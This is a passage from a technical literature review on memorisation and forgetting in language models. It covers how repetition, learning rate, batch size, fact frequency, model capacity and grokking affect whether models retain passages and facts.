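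Two studies suggest that low learning rates help a model keep or memorise text. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) trained very small models on English and then on Spanish until they reached the same Spanish loss. Models that learned Spanish at a lower learning rate forgot less English. In *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026), repeated data began to harm performance on new text after fewer repetitions when the learning rate started falling earlier. This may be because models fit repeated text more closely at low learning rates.

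Late exposure doesn't guarantee retention, however, as Bergsma and colleagues found when they cut the rate sharply late in training.

Forgetting also happens when the learning rate never falls. In *Train Smarter, Not Longer*, Zuo, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained a 100-million-parameter model on 500 billion tokens at a constant learning rate, without repeating any text. At several points they compared the model's loss on earlier training text with its loss on unseen text. The advantage for earlier text was greatest about 150 million tokens after the model had seen it, and mostly disappeared between 1 billion and 5 billion tokens after. This pattern was almost the same at every checkpoint from 20 billion to 500 billion tokens.

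That model was much smaller than Hubble's and saw each text only once, so the time it took to forget may not apply to Hubble's models. But in Hubble's first-quarter run, the model trained on 75 billion tokens of other text after the last copies. The falling rate probably affected how much each Hubble model forgot, but it is unlikely to be the only cause.

Zuo and colleagues also varied the interval between repetitions. When they repeated a dataset every 4 billion tokens, the loss on new text fell as quickly as it did with fresh data. They take this to mean that the model had forgotten each text by the time it saw it again. If so, when copies are far enough apart, the model may relearn the same thing each time instead of adding to what it has retained.

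### Repeated book excerpts

Xu and colleagues trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on 83 billion tokens, about 2% of which came from Project Gutenberg, a library of public-domain books. They repeated groups of 500 excerpts between 1 and 128 times. Each excerpt was 8,192 tokens long.

The table shows how well two of the models could continue an excerpt for 500 tokens when given its first 500. Overlap is the share of the true continuation that the model reproduced in the right order, and unrelated texts score about 0.18. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about each token of the true continuation. A value of 1 means complete confidence in the right token, and 10 means the model is as uncertain as if choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

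| Copies | Overlap, 1 billion | Overlap, 8 billion | Perplexity, 1 billion | Perplexity, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.181 | 0.185 | 26.0 | 16.1 |
| 8 | 0.183 | 0.191 | 12.7 | 3.4 |
| 64 | 0.522 | 0.888 | 1.13 | 1.02 |
| 128 | 0.744 | 0.965 | 1.05 | 1.01 |

After eight copies of the passage, the 8-billion-parameter model's perplexity had fallen from 16.1 to 3.4, but the overlap between its output and the passage had barely changed. A perplexity of 3.4 corresponds to a typical probability of about 29% for each correct token, so the model soon makes a mistake and then continues from the wrong text. The circuit may therefore have been growing stronger for many copies before the model could recite the passage, even if extraction rose suddenly.

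Substantial recitation began at about 64 copies of an excerpt in the 1-billion-parameter model, 32 in the 3-billion model and 16 in the 8-billion model. With 128 copies, the 8-billion model reproduced 8,000 tokens perfectly from a 50-token prompt for 248 of the 500 excerpts. Xu and colleagues suggest that a 70-billion model might need only two or three copies, but this is a long extrapolation from three model sizes.

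The same number of copies can also produce no recitation if the passage begins deep inside the training sequence. Xu and colleagues replaced the first 4,000 tokens of each repeated excerpt with unrelated book text, so that the repeated part began after it. After 128 copies, overlap was still only 0.181 in both models. But the 8-billion-parameter model's perplexity fell from 82 after one copy to 3.6, so it had learned a good deal about the text that extraction tests alone would have missed.

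Xu and colleagues also trained 1-billion-parameter models on the same number of tokens with different batch sizes, which changed the number of updates between copies of an excerpt. Making the batches four times larger cut the total number of updates from 170,005 to 42,501. The number of copies and their share of the data stayed the same, but the average gap between copies of an excerpt that appeared 128 times fell from about 1,330 updates to about 330. Models trained with larger batches reproduced more of the excerpts, with overlap up to 0.15 higher for the most repeated ones.

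This fits the idea that updates on other text damage a memorising circuit between exposures. But the models trained with larger batches also predicted ordinary text less well (a perplexity of 22.9 compared with 18.7), so the gap between copies may not be the only reason for the difference.

*Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (von Arx and Dieudonné, 2026) compares two ways of presenting the same excerpts to 3-billion-parameter models. One model read them in the normal order. The other received each copy with a section moved from the middle to the end, and had to predict that section from the text on both sides. The split points varied between copies.

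A 32-token continuation counted as extractable if the model gave it a probability of at least 0.1%. With text in the normal order, extraction rose with the number of copies but gradually levelled off, roughly following the logarithmic curve that Carlini and colleagues had found. With rearranged text, extraction rose more slowly at first but almost in a straight line, and at 128 copies it was higher than with normal text. The shape of the curve therefore depends partly on whether every copy trains the same predictions.

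### Near-duplicates

Inexact copies of a passage can reinforce one another. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) wrote 100-token sequences, inserted ten versions of each into books, and fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on those books. They measured how well the model's loss distinguished inserted sequences from new ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

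| Versions in the training data | Score |
|---|---|
| One copy | 0.59 |
| Ten versions, 32 tokens replaced in each variant | 0.68 |
| Ten versions, 4 tokens replaced in each variant | 0.87 |
| Ten exact copies | 0.90 |

This suggests that a circuit's support includes every example that trains the same weights in the same direction, not just exact repeats. It also means earlier studies often undercounted support. Shilov and colleagues examined duplicated sequences in the Pile, a large public collection of training text. Almost 30% of them also had at least one near-duplicate that differed by no more than four tokens, and 10% had as many near-duplicates as exact ones.

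Overlap with other text is also linked to memorisation in fine-tuning. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) finds that, in a set of Enron emails, memorised sequences shared more long strings of text with the rest of the data than unmemorised sequences did.

Complete rewording seems to help much less with verbatim memory. When Wei and colleagues replaced repeated exam questions with paraphrases, their models scored no better than chance on the original questions.

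### Do all memorised passages need repair?

If repeated copies preserve a passage by repairing the damage from training on other text, passages that are damaged more should need more copies. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, looked for this pattern in Pythia models trained on the Pile. They compared memorised passages that appeared more than five times in the training data with those that appeared five times or fewer. They also included two groups of passages that the final model had not memorised, with similar numbers of copies.

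At each checkpoint, the researchers simulated a training step and measured whether the update from other text pointed in a direction that would help or harm the model's memory of each passage. In the 1-billion-parameter model, updates from other text harmed memory of the often-repeated passages from about step 256 onwards, and this conflict grew until the end of training. For the rare memorised passages, the average effect was close to zero.

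Eichin and colleagues conclude that the model's memory of often-repeated passages needs continued repair from further copies, while its memory of rare passages lasts because other updates hardly disturb it. This partly supports Pope's account of repair, but it also suggests that a memorising circuit can survive with little repair. Similarly, the classifiers that Maini and colleagues studied were slow to forget rare images.

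The evidence is limited. Each group had only 32 passages, and the simulated steps relied on estimates of Adam's running averages because the Pythia checkpoints don't include them. Some passages in the rare group may also have had near-duplicates that reinforced them. Eichin and colleagues selected only passages that the final model had memorised, so the rare group can't show how often a model loses a passage it has seen only a few times.

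## How often must a fact appear before a language model learns and keeps it?

A language model can recite a passage word for word yet fail a simple question about it, or answer questions about a fact without being able to reproduce any sentence that stated it. In *FICTIONALQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) test recitation by extraction, and knowledge by asking questions about facts that appeared only in documents the model was trained on.

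Support for a passage comes from its copies and near-copies, but a fact may get support from every sentence that states it, so the two have to be counted differently. For example, "Paris is the capital of France" and "the French capital, Paris" may both strengthen the same circuit.

A model can learn to recite a repeated text without being able to answer questions about the facts in it. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) describe their earlier work on models trained on one fixed biography for each invented person. The models could complete the biographies but answered almost no questions about those people, even after training on questions about others.

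### Counting the documents behind a fact

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, made the first large measurement of how often facts appear in training data. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", for example, they counted the training documents that mention both Dante and Florence, using software that matches names in text to database entries. The counts are rough. When they checked one document for each of 300 questions by hand, 33% contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant.

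BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters (trainable weights), answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when 10 training documents mentioned both the name in the question and the name in the answer, and over 55% when 10,000 did. The questions about rare facts were not inherently harder, since people who could read the background text were most accurate on the questions with the fewest such documents, as were smaller models given the right Wikipedia paragraph.

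To test for causation, Kandpal and colleagues took 100 questions from each frequency band, deleted every document that matched them (about 30% of the training data) and retrained a 4.8-billion-parameter model. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that had many matching documents but changed little on questions that had few, most of which the original model already got wrong.

So the documents caused the knowledge. But the deletion left every question with zero documents, so it can't show how accuracy differs between 100 documents and 1,000. It also can't separate facts the model never learned from facts it learned and lost.

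Accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 documents rose with the logarithm of model size. Kandpal and colleagues extended that trend and estimated that a BLOOM model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people, roughly six million times as many as the largest one. This extrapolates very far from one family of models. But Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, describe failures on rarely mentioned knowledge that persist in larger models.

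### Facts that appear only once

Models get some rare facts wrong because the facts were never in the training data, not because the models failed to learn them or forgot them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) estimates how many such errors to expect for arbitrary facts, like birthdays, that no pattern predicts. The estimate uses the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once.

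The idea comes from Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. Suppose the training data contains 10,000 statements of someone's birthday, and 2,000 of them are about people whose birthday appears nowhere else. Then about 20% of new statements from the same source should be about people who aren't in the data. A model that always names a date will get nearly all of those wrong.

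The estimate uses singletons only to measure what is missing from the training data. It would hold even for a model that remembered every fact after one exposure, so it is not evidence that models forget facts they have seen once.

An earlier version of the argument, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), adds that there is no statistical reason for a model to invent answers about facts that appear more than once. Models still do this, and they do it more often for rarer concepts, a pattern that *PhantomBench* (2026) describes as well established. When a model gets a repeated fact wrong, the more likely causes are limited capacity and damage to the stored fact between exposures.

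### How many facts fit in a model

Allen-Zhu and Li measured capacity by training models only on biographies of invented people. Each biography gave a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work, mostly chosen at random, so the researchers could calculate that it held 47.6 bits of information, not counting the name. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

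With 1,000 exposures per person, models of many sizes and shapes stored up to about 2 bits per parameter. With 100 exposures, they stored about 1 bit. A model with 100 million parameters could therefore hold roughly 4 million biographies at 1,000 exposures and 2 million at 100. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a later estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter, which is based on a different measure of memorisation.

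In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, models stored only twice as much after 1,000 exposures as after 100. The spacing of exposures also differed. With data on 100,000 people, the 100-exposure runs used smaller batches, so they took about 140,000 steps, compared with about 175,000 for the 1,000-exposure runs. Each person therefore appeared about once every 1,400 steps in the 100-exposure runs and once every 175 steps in the 1,000-exposure runs.

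Their most useful experiment for the frequency hypothesis kept the number of exposures fixed and changed the other text in the training data. One-eighth of the training tokens came from the biographies they wanted the model to learn, and the rest was filler. The table shows how much of the useful knowledge these models stored, relative to models trained with 100 exposures and no filler.

| Filler | Exposures of useful biographies | Useful knowledge stored |
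|---|---|---|
| 100 million other people | 100 | One-twentieth |
| 100 million other people | 300 | One-third |
| 100 million other people | 1,000 | About three-quarters |
| 1,000 other people, repeated constantly | 100 | The same |
| 100 million other people, with a marker before each useful biography | 100 | Half |

Both kinds of filler made the gaps between useful exposures eight times longer, but only one did any harm, so longer gaps can't explain the loss by themselves. Interference is a likely explanation. A model soon fits 1,000 biographies that are repeated constantly, after which they produce almost no gradient, but it can't fit the biographies of 100 million people, most of whom appear at most once. Those biographies keep producing large updates that disturb what the model has stored.

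The marker helped without adding exposures. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that models can detect which sources are rich in knowledge and prioritise them. The marker may also let the model store the useful biographies in partly separate weights, which would protect the biographies in the same way as the reserved neurons in *Memorization Sinks*.

### Why limited capacity produces a threshold

A model trained only on biographies stores steadily more facts as its capacity grows. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed biographies with ordinary web text and found that models learned almost nothing from the biographies until these made up a large enough share of the text. A 70-million-parameter model learned almost nothing about 320,000 invented people when their biographies made up 25% of the text or less. Above 30%, its accuracy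 began to climb. For a 410-million-parameter model and 1.28 million people, accuracy was near zero at 30% and about 80% at 40%.

Longer training didn't help much. When the biographies made up 20% of the text, each person appeared about 3,000 times in the smaller model's training and about 200 times in the larger one's, and both models still scored near zero. In Allen-Zhu and Li's measurements, 1,000 exposures were enough to fill a model to capacity when there was no other text.

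Gu and colleagues explain this as a packing problem. A model has limited room, and the best use of each bit is whatever reduces the average loss most. If a fact accounts for a share f of the model's predictions, storing one bit of it reduces the average loss by about f. Web text competes for the same room. Suppose the best possible loss on web text for a model of capacity M is

C + A / M^α

where C, A and α are constants. One more bit of capacity then reduces that loss by αA / M^(α+1), an amount that shrinks as the model grows, because a larger model has already stored the most useful patterns. If facts make up a small part of the training text, a fact is worth storing only when

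f > αA / M^(α+1)

The change is abrupt in the experiments because all the invented people appear equally often and so cross the threshold together. Natural facts vary in frequency and should cross it one by one, which would make overall accuracy rise gradually.

To test the formula, Gu and colleagues made 100 groups of invented people appear at different frequencies and found the frequency below which each model's accuracy dropped under 80%. This threshold was inversely proportional to model size raised to the power 1.15, compared with a predicted 1.28. At the measured rate, a model ten times larger can learn facts about 14 times rarer. In three families of openly released models, larger models also generally had lower thresholds for real facts, with Wikipedia page views used as a proxy for frequency.

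Discarding some of the facts can help a model learn more of them. Gu and colleagues kept the biographies of a random subset of the 1.28 million people while holding biographies' share of the text fixed, so each remaining person appeared more often. Accuracy was about 40% when they kept 56% of the people but near zero when they kept 62.5%, although each person appeared only 10% less often in the second case.

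The training time needed is also evidence against a fixed number of exposures. If each fact needed a fixed number, halving the biographies' share of the text would double the training time. This roughly held when the share was above 40%, but below that the time grew much faster, at least exponentially.

These results strongly favor frequency over a simple count of updates, but they don't establish Pope's explanation of why frequency matters. In the packing account, a model fails to keep a rare fact because something else reduces the loss more, whether or not the fact gets enough updates to repair it.

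In the filler experiment, adding biographies that the model saw less than once on average cut the useful knowledge it learned by a factor of 20 at 100 exposures. Limited capacity probably isn't the only cause, because such rarely seen biographies should take up less room than the useful ones and not displace them. Most of the loss disappeared with longer training, as we would expect if interference slows learning and capacity limits how much the model eventually learns.

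The packing account applies beyond memorised facts. Gu and colleagues saw similar thresholds when they trained models on worked examples of calculating the slope between two points. A circuit that serves many different inputs may therefore also fail to form if those inputs make up too little of the training data.

### What remains after each exposure

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, tracked how a language model learned and forgot facts. They resumed training OLMo-7B and inserted invented passages, such as one about a government of Mars. They trained it on each passage once, ten times in the same words, or ten times in different words, with 100 steps between exposures. After every step, they measured the probability the model assigned to a key phrase.

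Each exposure raised the probability, which then declined until the next one. The first exposure gave the largest gain, which fits the idea that updates shrink as the remaining error shrinks. Gains were larger in the 7-billion-parameter model than in a 1-billion-parameter one, but no larger late in pretraining than early on.

After the last exposure, the gain fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of time, so the model lost about as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. In the long run, this decline is slower than the steady halving that weight decay produces.

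Chang and colleagues extended these lines to the point where nothing would remain and called that point a learnability threshold. If a fact appears less often than this, the model loses each gain before the fact appears again, and longer training never makes the model learn it. This is the clearest version of Pope's argument applied to facts. However, the threshold is an extrapolation, and Chang and colleagues caution that the real one may differ and probably varies between kinds of fact.

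Reducing the batch size from 2,048 to 128 increased the effect of each exposure, but the model forgot faster, and the estimated threshold, measured in tokens of training text, shrank by a factor of dozens. Xu and colleagues' models also retained repeated book excerpts better with larger batches.

The capacity threshold and the forgetting threshold lead to similar predictions about rare facts, so finding a threshold doesn't show which is the cause. But if forgetting is the cause, moving the same exposures closer together should help the model learn a fact even when the fact's overall frequency stays the same. If capacity is the cause, a fact learned this way should disappear again once the exposures spread out.

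### The circuit that every fact needs

The circuits for different facts overlap. To complete a sentence about where someone was born, a model has to combine the parts of the name, look up what it has stored about that person, and carry the birthplace to the end of the sentence. The same attention heads can do much of this work regardless of who the person is.

*How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) reports that this shared machinery has to develop before a model can learn much about individuals. The researchers trained a model with 44 million parameters on invented biographies, then tested it on each person using wordings it had not seen for that person. The model quickly learned which answers were common overall, then made no visible progress for a long time before it began to learn facts about particular people.

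To find out what was changing during the plateau, they saved the model's attention patterns at different times and imposed them on a new model as it trained. With patterns from after the plateau, the new model had no plateau. Patterns from very early in training worked worse than those of an untrained model, probably because the model at that stage used the kind of question and ignored the name.

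In this case a general circuit formed first and the memorised facts depend on it, whereas in Pope's account memorising circuits form early and general ones replace them. Updates on other people therefore help the model learn and keep facts about a rarely mentioned person, because they help build and maintain the shared part of the circuit.

The length of the plateau was almost proportional to the number of people. Doubling the population roughly doubled the plateau but halved how often each person appeared, so the plateau ended after about the same number of exposures per person. Making some people much more common than others shortened the plateau and helped the shared circuit form, but the model then learned facts about the rare people more slowly.

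Zucchet and colleagues also found that as soon as the model learned facts about the people in its training data, it began to give confident answers about people it had never seen. When they later fine-tuned it on new people, the facts stored in its feed-forward layers quickly deteriorated. Similarly, ten later facts made Qwen3-4B fail on an earlier one.

### Following real facts through training

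Researchers can easily control how often invented facts appear, but they need natural text to test whether the same patterns matter in practice. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) labelled the people, places and other things mentioned in each piece of text from English Wikipedia, including indirect mentions such as "the team", and trained models on that text. They then counted how often the two parts of a fact appeared together. This count predicted the models' accuracy better than Wikipedia page views or the count for either part alone.

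Researchers tested a 1-billion-parameter model every 20,000 training steps and counted how often each fact had appeared since the previous test. Overall, the model made larger net gains on facts that appeared more often. But it forgot 5.2% of facts that had appeared over 1,000 times in an interval, and learned 8% of those that had appeared 1 to 10 times.

This shows that frequent exposure doesn't guarantee retention, but it may not mean that frequent facts are easier to forget once learned. A model can forget only what it already knows, and it knows more of the frequent facts. Gottesman and colleagues seem to have calculated the percentages from all facts seen in the interval, not just those the model already knew, so frequent facts would show more forgetting even if the model were equally likely to forget any fact it knew. The counts also leave out earlier intervals, so a fact that appeared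 five times in one interval may have appeared many times before.

Timing mattered too. The model learned the largest share of facts in the last 20,000 steps, when the learning rate was lowest. It learned facts about countries and facts about religion best at different points in training.

Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, tested whether some model designs need fewer exposures than others to learn a fact. They trained four designs on the same Wikipedia text, each in a small version (about 200 million parameters) and a medium version (about 400 million). GPT-2 and LLaMA are transformers, while xLSTM and Mamba2 process text through a running memory. The table gives accuracy on multiple-choice questions, grouped by how many sentences mention both parts of the fact.

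| Design | Under 1,024 sentences, small | Under 1,024, medium | 1,024 or more, small | 1,024 or more, medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 26.2% | 28.6% | 83.4% | 87.5% |
| LLaMA | 29.1% | 32.7% | 88.7% | 85.4% |
| xLSTM | 26.4% | 29.0% | 79.4% | 82.2% |
| Mamba2 | 26.8% | 30.5% | 82.2% | 81.4% |

A larger model did better on the rarer facts in every design, but not consistently on the frequent ones. This seems to contradict *LMEnt*, where larger models improved on frequent facts and barely on rare ones. Much of the difference comes from the definitions, because *LMEnt* counted a fact as frequent if it appeared in at least 100 pieces of text, and many such facts would count as rarer under the 1,024 cutoff. Multiple-choice questions can also detect partial knowledge too weak for a model to produce the answer unaided.

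LLaMA's lead on rare facts conflicts with a finding by Allen-Zhu and Li, whose GPT-2 stored about 1.3 times as much as LLaMA after 100 exposures to each fact. However, they had given GPT-2 a newer method of tracking word positions. After 1,000 exposures, the two designs stored about the same amount. In both studies, a model's design seemed to matter most for facts that appeared less often in training.

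### Frequent names, unstable updates

Frequency can also matter long after the original exposures. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026) continued training three existing models on updated Wikipedia pages about 100 people and places. After each pass through the pages, they asked the models ten questions about each person or place and counted it as learned if the average score was at least 60%.

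The strongest predictor of whether the models learned the new information about a name was how often that name had appeared in the original pretraining. The models barely learned anything about rare names. With common names, they repeatedly learned, lost and relearned the information, even though the loss on the training pages kept falling.

The common names' advantage came mainly from what the models had already stored. Mousavi and colleagues selected up to 100 pages for each name, so extra updates in the new training were not the main cause. The experiment is therefore evidence that existing circuits make related facts easier to learn, but it also shows that they don't make the new facts last.

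The 60% cut-off exaggerates the contrast. A name whose score moves back and forth between 58% and 62% counts as learned and forgotten several times, while a rare name that never reaches 60% can't count as forgotten. But the gap in learning doesn't seem to arise because questions about rare names are harder. The best version of OLMo after training scored 56% on common names and 42% on rare ones, but when the original OLMo was given the right page, it scored 64% and 61%.

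More repetition didn't stabilise the facts. Mousavi and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter LLaMA model 100 times on just the main page for each name. Its score peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed. They also traced how the model's circuits for recalling facts changed during the ordinary continued training. After one pass, other connections had replaced most of those in the original circuits, which may explain why the knowledge was so unstable.

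### What frequency does inside the model

*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) provides the nearest evidence about internal structure. A single linear transformation can turn a model's internal representations of many countries into those of their capitals, and some other relations work the same way. The study found that such linear representations are strongly correlated with how often the related names appear together in the training data. The correlation held throughout pretraining, so it doesn't simply reflect the model becoming more capable.

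This fits the idea that frequent facts come to share a general circuit, while rare ones may need separate storage or go unlearned. But it is a correlation between frequency and structure, so it doesn't show that frequent updates maintain the shared structure.

A model can also learn to use frequency as a shortcut. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, asked models questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Early in training, the models tended to choose whichever country they had seen more often. Later they favoured the country in a particular position in the question, and finally they compared the countries' sizes.

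The early shortcut often gives the right answer because larger countries tend to get more mentions (a correlation of 0.62 on logarithmic scales). In small models trained on 1.1 billion tokens, the shortcut was strongest at step 200 and had largely faded by step 1,000. When Chan and colleagues changed the training text so that all countries appeared about equally often, the shortcut became much weaker and the models learned the correct comparison sooner. This is good evidence that uneven frequencies caused the shortcut.

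The correct method appeared only when worked comparisons made up at least 0.1% of the training text, and not at 0.01%. OLMo-2 models of up to 32 billion parameters, trained only on natural text, went through the same three stages in the same order, although not every stage appeared for every task and size.

So a strategy that works for many examples can still fade. But Chan and colleagues inferred the strategies from the models' answers, so they can't tell whether the circuit behind the shortcut disappeared or another one outweighed it. Some of the bias remained even late in training, when the small models were still more accurate if the right answer was the more common name.

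### More wordings and more related facts

In natural text, a frequent fact appears in more wordings and has more related facts around it, so its advantage may not come from the number of updates alone. Experiments with invented people avoid much of this problem. In the threshold test by Gu and colleagues, every person had the same kinds of details, chosen independently, and every detail had the same five possible wordings, yet which people the models learned still depended on how often each person appeared.

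Varied wording can also matter, but mainly for whether a model can use what it has stored. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models trained 1,000 times on one version of each biography stored only slightly less than models trained on 1,000 different versions, but were much worse at answering questions.

The evidence that varied wording slows forgetting is weaker. At the two earlier checkpoints that Chang and colleagues tested, facts faded more slowly after ten rewordings than after ten identical copies. At the last checkpoint, the forgetting rate for reworded sentences was the same in both cases, and knowledge that required combining several sentences faded faster after rewordings.

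Stating facts more briefly doesn't consistently help models learn them. Gu and colleagues added compact versions of real biographies, with just a name, birth date and occupation, while keeping the total share of biographical text fixed. This roughly tripled the frequency of each fact, and the model learned about 20 times as many facts. But Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that models learned least when they trained on structured lists of fictional facts without the varied documents, even though the lists appeared more often. The compact biographies may have helped because the model also read the same facts in ordinary prose.

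The effect of related facts is harder to separate from that of frequency. The documents that Kandpal and colleagues deleted contained other information about the same people and places, which might have helped the model guess the answer. Mentions also vary in how explicit they are. For facts that appeared over 1,000 times, Gottesman and colleagues found that correct answers were associated with more text that named both parts of the fact directly, instead of using a pronoun or description. Two facts that appear equally often can therefore give their circuits different amounts of useful training.

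## When a general and a memorising circuit compete, does serving more examples decide it?

Small networks that learn arithmetic show competition between circuits more directly than comparisons of frequent and rare facts do, because those facts belong to different training examples. In the arithmetic networks, one general circuit and a collection of memorising circuits can each fit the whole training set, and researchers can watch one replace the other.

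### Grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers to fill in tables of operations such as division modulo 97. They represented each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the network could learn its meaning only from the equations that contained it. In the best-known run, the network trained on half of the table and fitted that half within 1,000 steps. It could answer almost none of the other half until about step 100,000, and it needed close to a million steps to answer nearly all of it. Power and colleagues called this delayed improvement grokking.

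The delay depended strongly on the amount of data. On a task about reordering five objects, when the training set held 25% to 30% of the equations, removing one more percentage point of the data raised the median time to generalise by 40% to 50%. With much larger training sets, accuracy on seen and unseen equations rose roughly together. The frequency hypothesis would explain this, because more examples give a general circuit more support, but so would any account in which more data makes memorising harder.

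### Pope's explanation and Shah's objections

Pope explained grokking as a long series of mergers. Circuits that each store one answer combine into circuits that serve several examples, and these combine again until a single circuit computes the whole operation. In a replication of the original result, the training and test losses spiked at the same moments, and Pope suggested that each spike marked a merger.

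In Shah's earlier account, which had no gradual mergers, memorising takes a complicated function, so training raises the probability of each right answer only to, say, 0.95. The network then drifts until it finds the general solution, which is simpler and can easily reach 0.99, and quickly becomes confident in it.

Pope objected that the switch isn't quick. In the best-known run, the rise in test accuracy took about 770,000 steps, and it looks sudden only because the graph has a logarithmic time axis. In the replication, the test loss also began to fall about 10,000 steps before the training loss. Shah agreed that the simplicity account had not predicted this. But it is also hard to explain on Pope's account, because training examples can reinforce a circuit only through the training loss.

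In the comments under the post, Shah objected that if the memorising circuits already gave every right answer a probability near 1, the gradient would be close to zero and nothing would replace them. Since they are replaced, their probabilities must be lower, and Shah thought this might be because only one example reinforces each circuit. Shah therefore also relied on the number of examples supporting a circuit, but to explain why memorising circuits stay weak rather than why they fade.

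Pope had also cited the fact that weight decay and minibatch noise speed up generalisation as evidence for his account. Shah replied that the simplicity account makes the same prediction if both weaken memorising circuits more than general ones. And if networks generally learn by merging small circuits, it is unclear why language models don't usually show grokking. Shah suspected that most networks do learn by merging and that this produces smooth improvement. Arithmetic might be unusual because there are few useful intermediate steps between memorising and the complete solution.

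### Raising the learning rate

As a test, Shah proposed multiplying the learning rate by 100 once grokking starts. If the network has already found the general solution and is slow only because the gradients are tiny, the rest of grokking should go about 100 times faster. If grokking is instead a sequence of mergers, it should be harder to speed up.

Tom Lieberum, an interpretability researcher, tried this on modular addition. A 100-fold increase wrecked the network's accuracy, but a tenfold increase at step 300 cut the remaining time from about 1,700 steps to 150. Shah at first took this as fairly strong support. But test accuracy had already reached almost 50% when the network finished fitting its training data. Shah pointed out that a network could reach about that accuracy just by learning that x + y equals y + x, so the early part of the rise may not have been grokking.

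In further runs, raising the learning rate partway through training had inconsistent effects. When Pope raised it 50-fold after 1,000 steps, the network generalised fully sooner than it did at the default rate, but with a tenfold increase it never generalised fully. Training accuracy collapsed immediately after both increases. On the task with five objects, Lieberum found no increase that helped. On modular division, a rate five times higher worked very well when used from the beginning but destroyed the network's progress when Lieberum introduced it partway through.

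Shah withdrew the prediction. The runs don't support Pope either, because a higher learning rate scales the updates to every circuit and nobody measured how many examples each circuit served.

### Parameter efficiency

The following year, Shah and others at Google DeepMind turned the simplicity account into a theory that makes sharper predictions. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, replaced simplicity with parameter efficiency, the confidence a circuit produces for a given size of weights. In their account, training with weight decay minimises

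training loss + (α/2) × (sum of squared weights)

where α sets the strength of the decay. Even after a circuit gets every training example right, a larger output still lowers the training loss, so the gradient keeps pushing its weights up against the decay.

Suppose two circuits give the same answers on the training data. Shifting output from one to the other leaves the training loss unchanged, but it reduces the sum of squared weights if the circuit that grows needs less weight to produce that output. Gradient descent can therefore keep lowering the total of training loss and weight penalty by strengthening the efficient circuit and weakening the other, even when the network already fits its data almost perfectly.

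Generalisation is delayed only if the general circuit is more efficient but forms more slowly. Varma and colleagues showed this in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables, one right on all examples and the other right only on the training examples. Training could change only how strongly each table contributed. The general table needed half as much weight for the same output but started with a much weaker learning signal. Its contribution hardly grew for about 2,500 steps, and then it replaced the memorising table. When they made the general table need more weight than the memorising table for the same output, its contribution never grew. When they let both tables learn at the same speed, there was no delay.

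Both tables served every training example, so the training loss pushed equally on the strength of each. A general circuit can therefore replace a memorising one without serving more examples. The simulation can't show that this happens in real networks, because the researchers chose the costs themselves.

They also followed the two kinds of circuit in a real network learning addition modulo 113. Because earlier work had identified the general algorithm such networks learn, which uses sines and cosines, they could estimate how much of the output came from it and attribute the rest to memorising. By step 200 the network fitted all its training data. The general circuit's contribution overtook the memorising circuit's by about step 1,500, and by step 4,000 the memorising circuit's contribution was close to zero. These measurements are more direct evidence that memorising circuits fade than any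 count of forgotten examples, although they tend to overestimate the general circuit's contribution and underestimate the memorising circuit's.

### The critical dataset size

The general circuit for modular addition works for any pair of numbers, so it needs no extra weight when the training set grows. Memorising needs more weight for almost every example added. With enough examples, the general circuit needs less weight than the memorising one. Varma and colleagues call the dataset size at which the two need equal weight the critical dataset size.

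Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the general circuit needs a sum of squared weights of 400 to reach a given confidence, and memorising needs 2 for each example.

| Training examples | Cost of general circuit | Cost of memorising | Support of general circuit | Support of each memorising circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 400 | 200 | 100 | 1 |
| 200 | 400 | 400 | 200 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 400 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1 |

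With fewer than 200 examples, memorising is more efficient than the general circuit, even though the general circuit serves far more examples than any single memorising circuit. Above 200, the general circuit is more efficient.

To measure how large the weights need to be in practice, Varma and colleagues trained some networks on random labels, which only memorising can fit, and others on datasets large enough for the general algorithm to produce over 95% of the output. As the dataset grew, the memorising networks needed larger weights to reach the same output, while the general ones did not. The weight size needed varied widely between random seeds, and a few memorising networks needed smaller weights than the general ones.

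Near the critical dataset size, neither kind of circuit should dominate. Out of 200 runs on 1,500 to 2,050 examples, at least six showed a delayed rise that ended at only partial accuracy, which the researchers call semi-grokking. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising fully.

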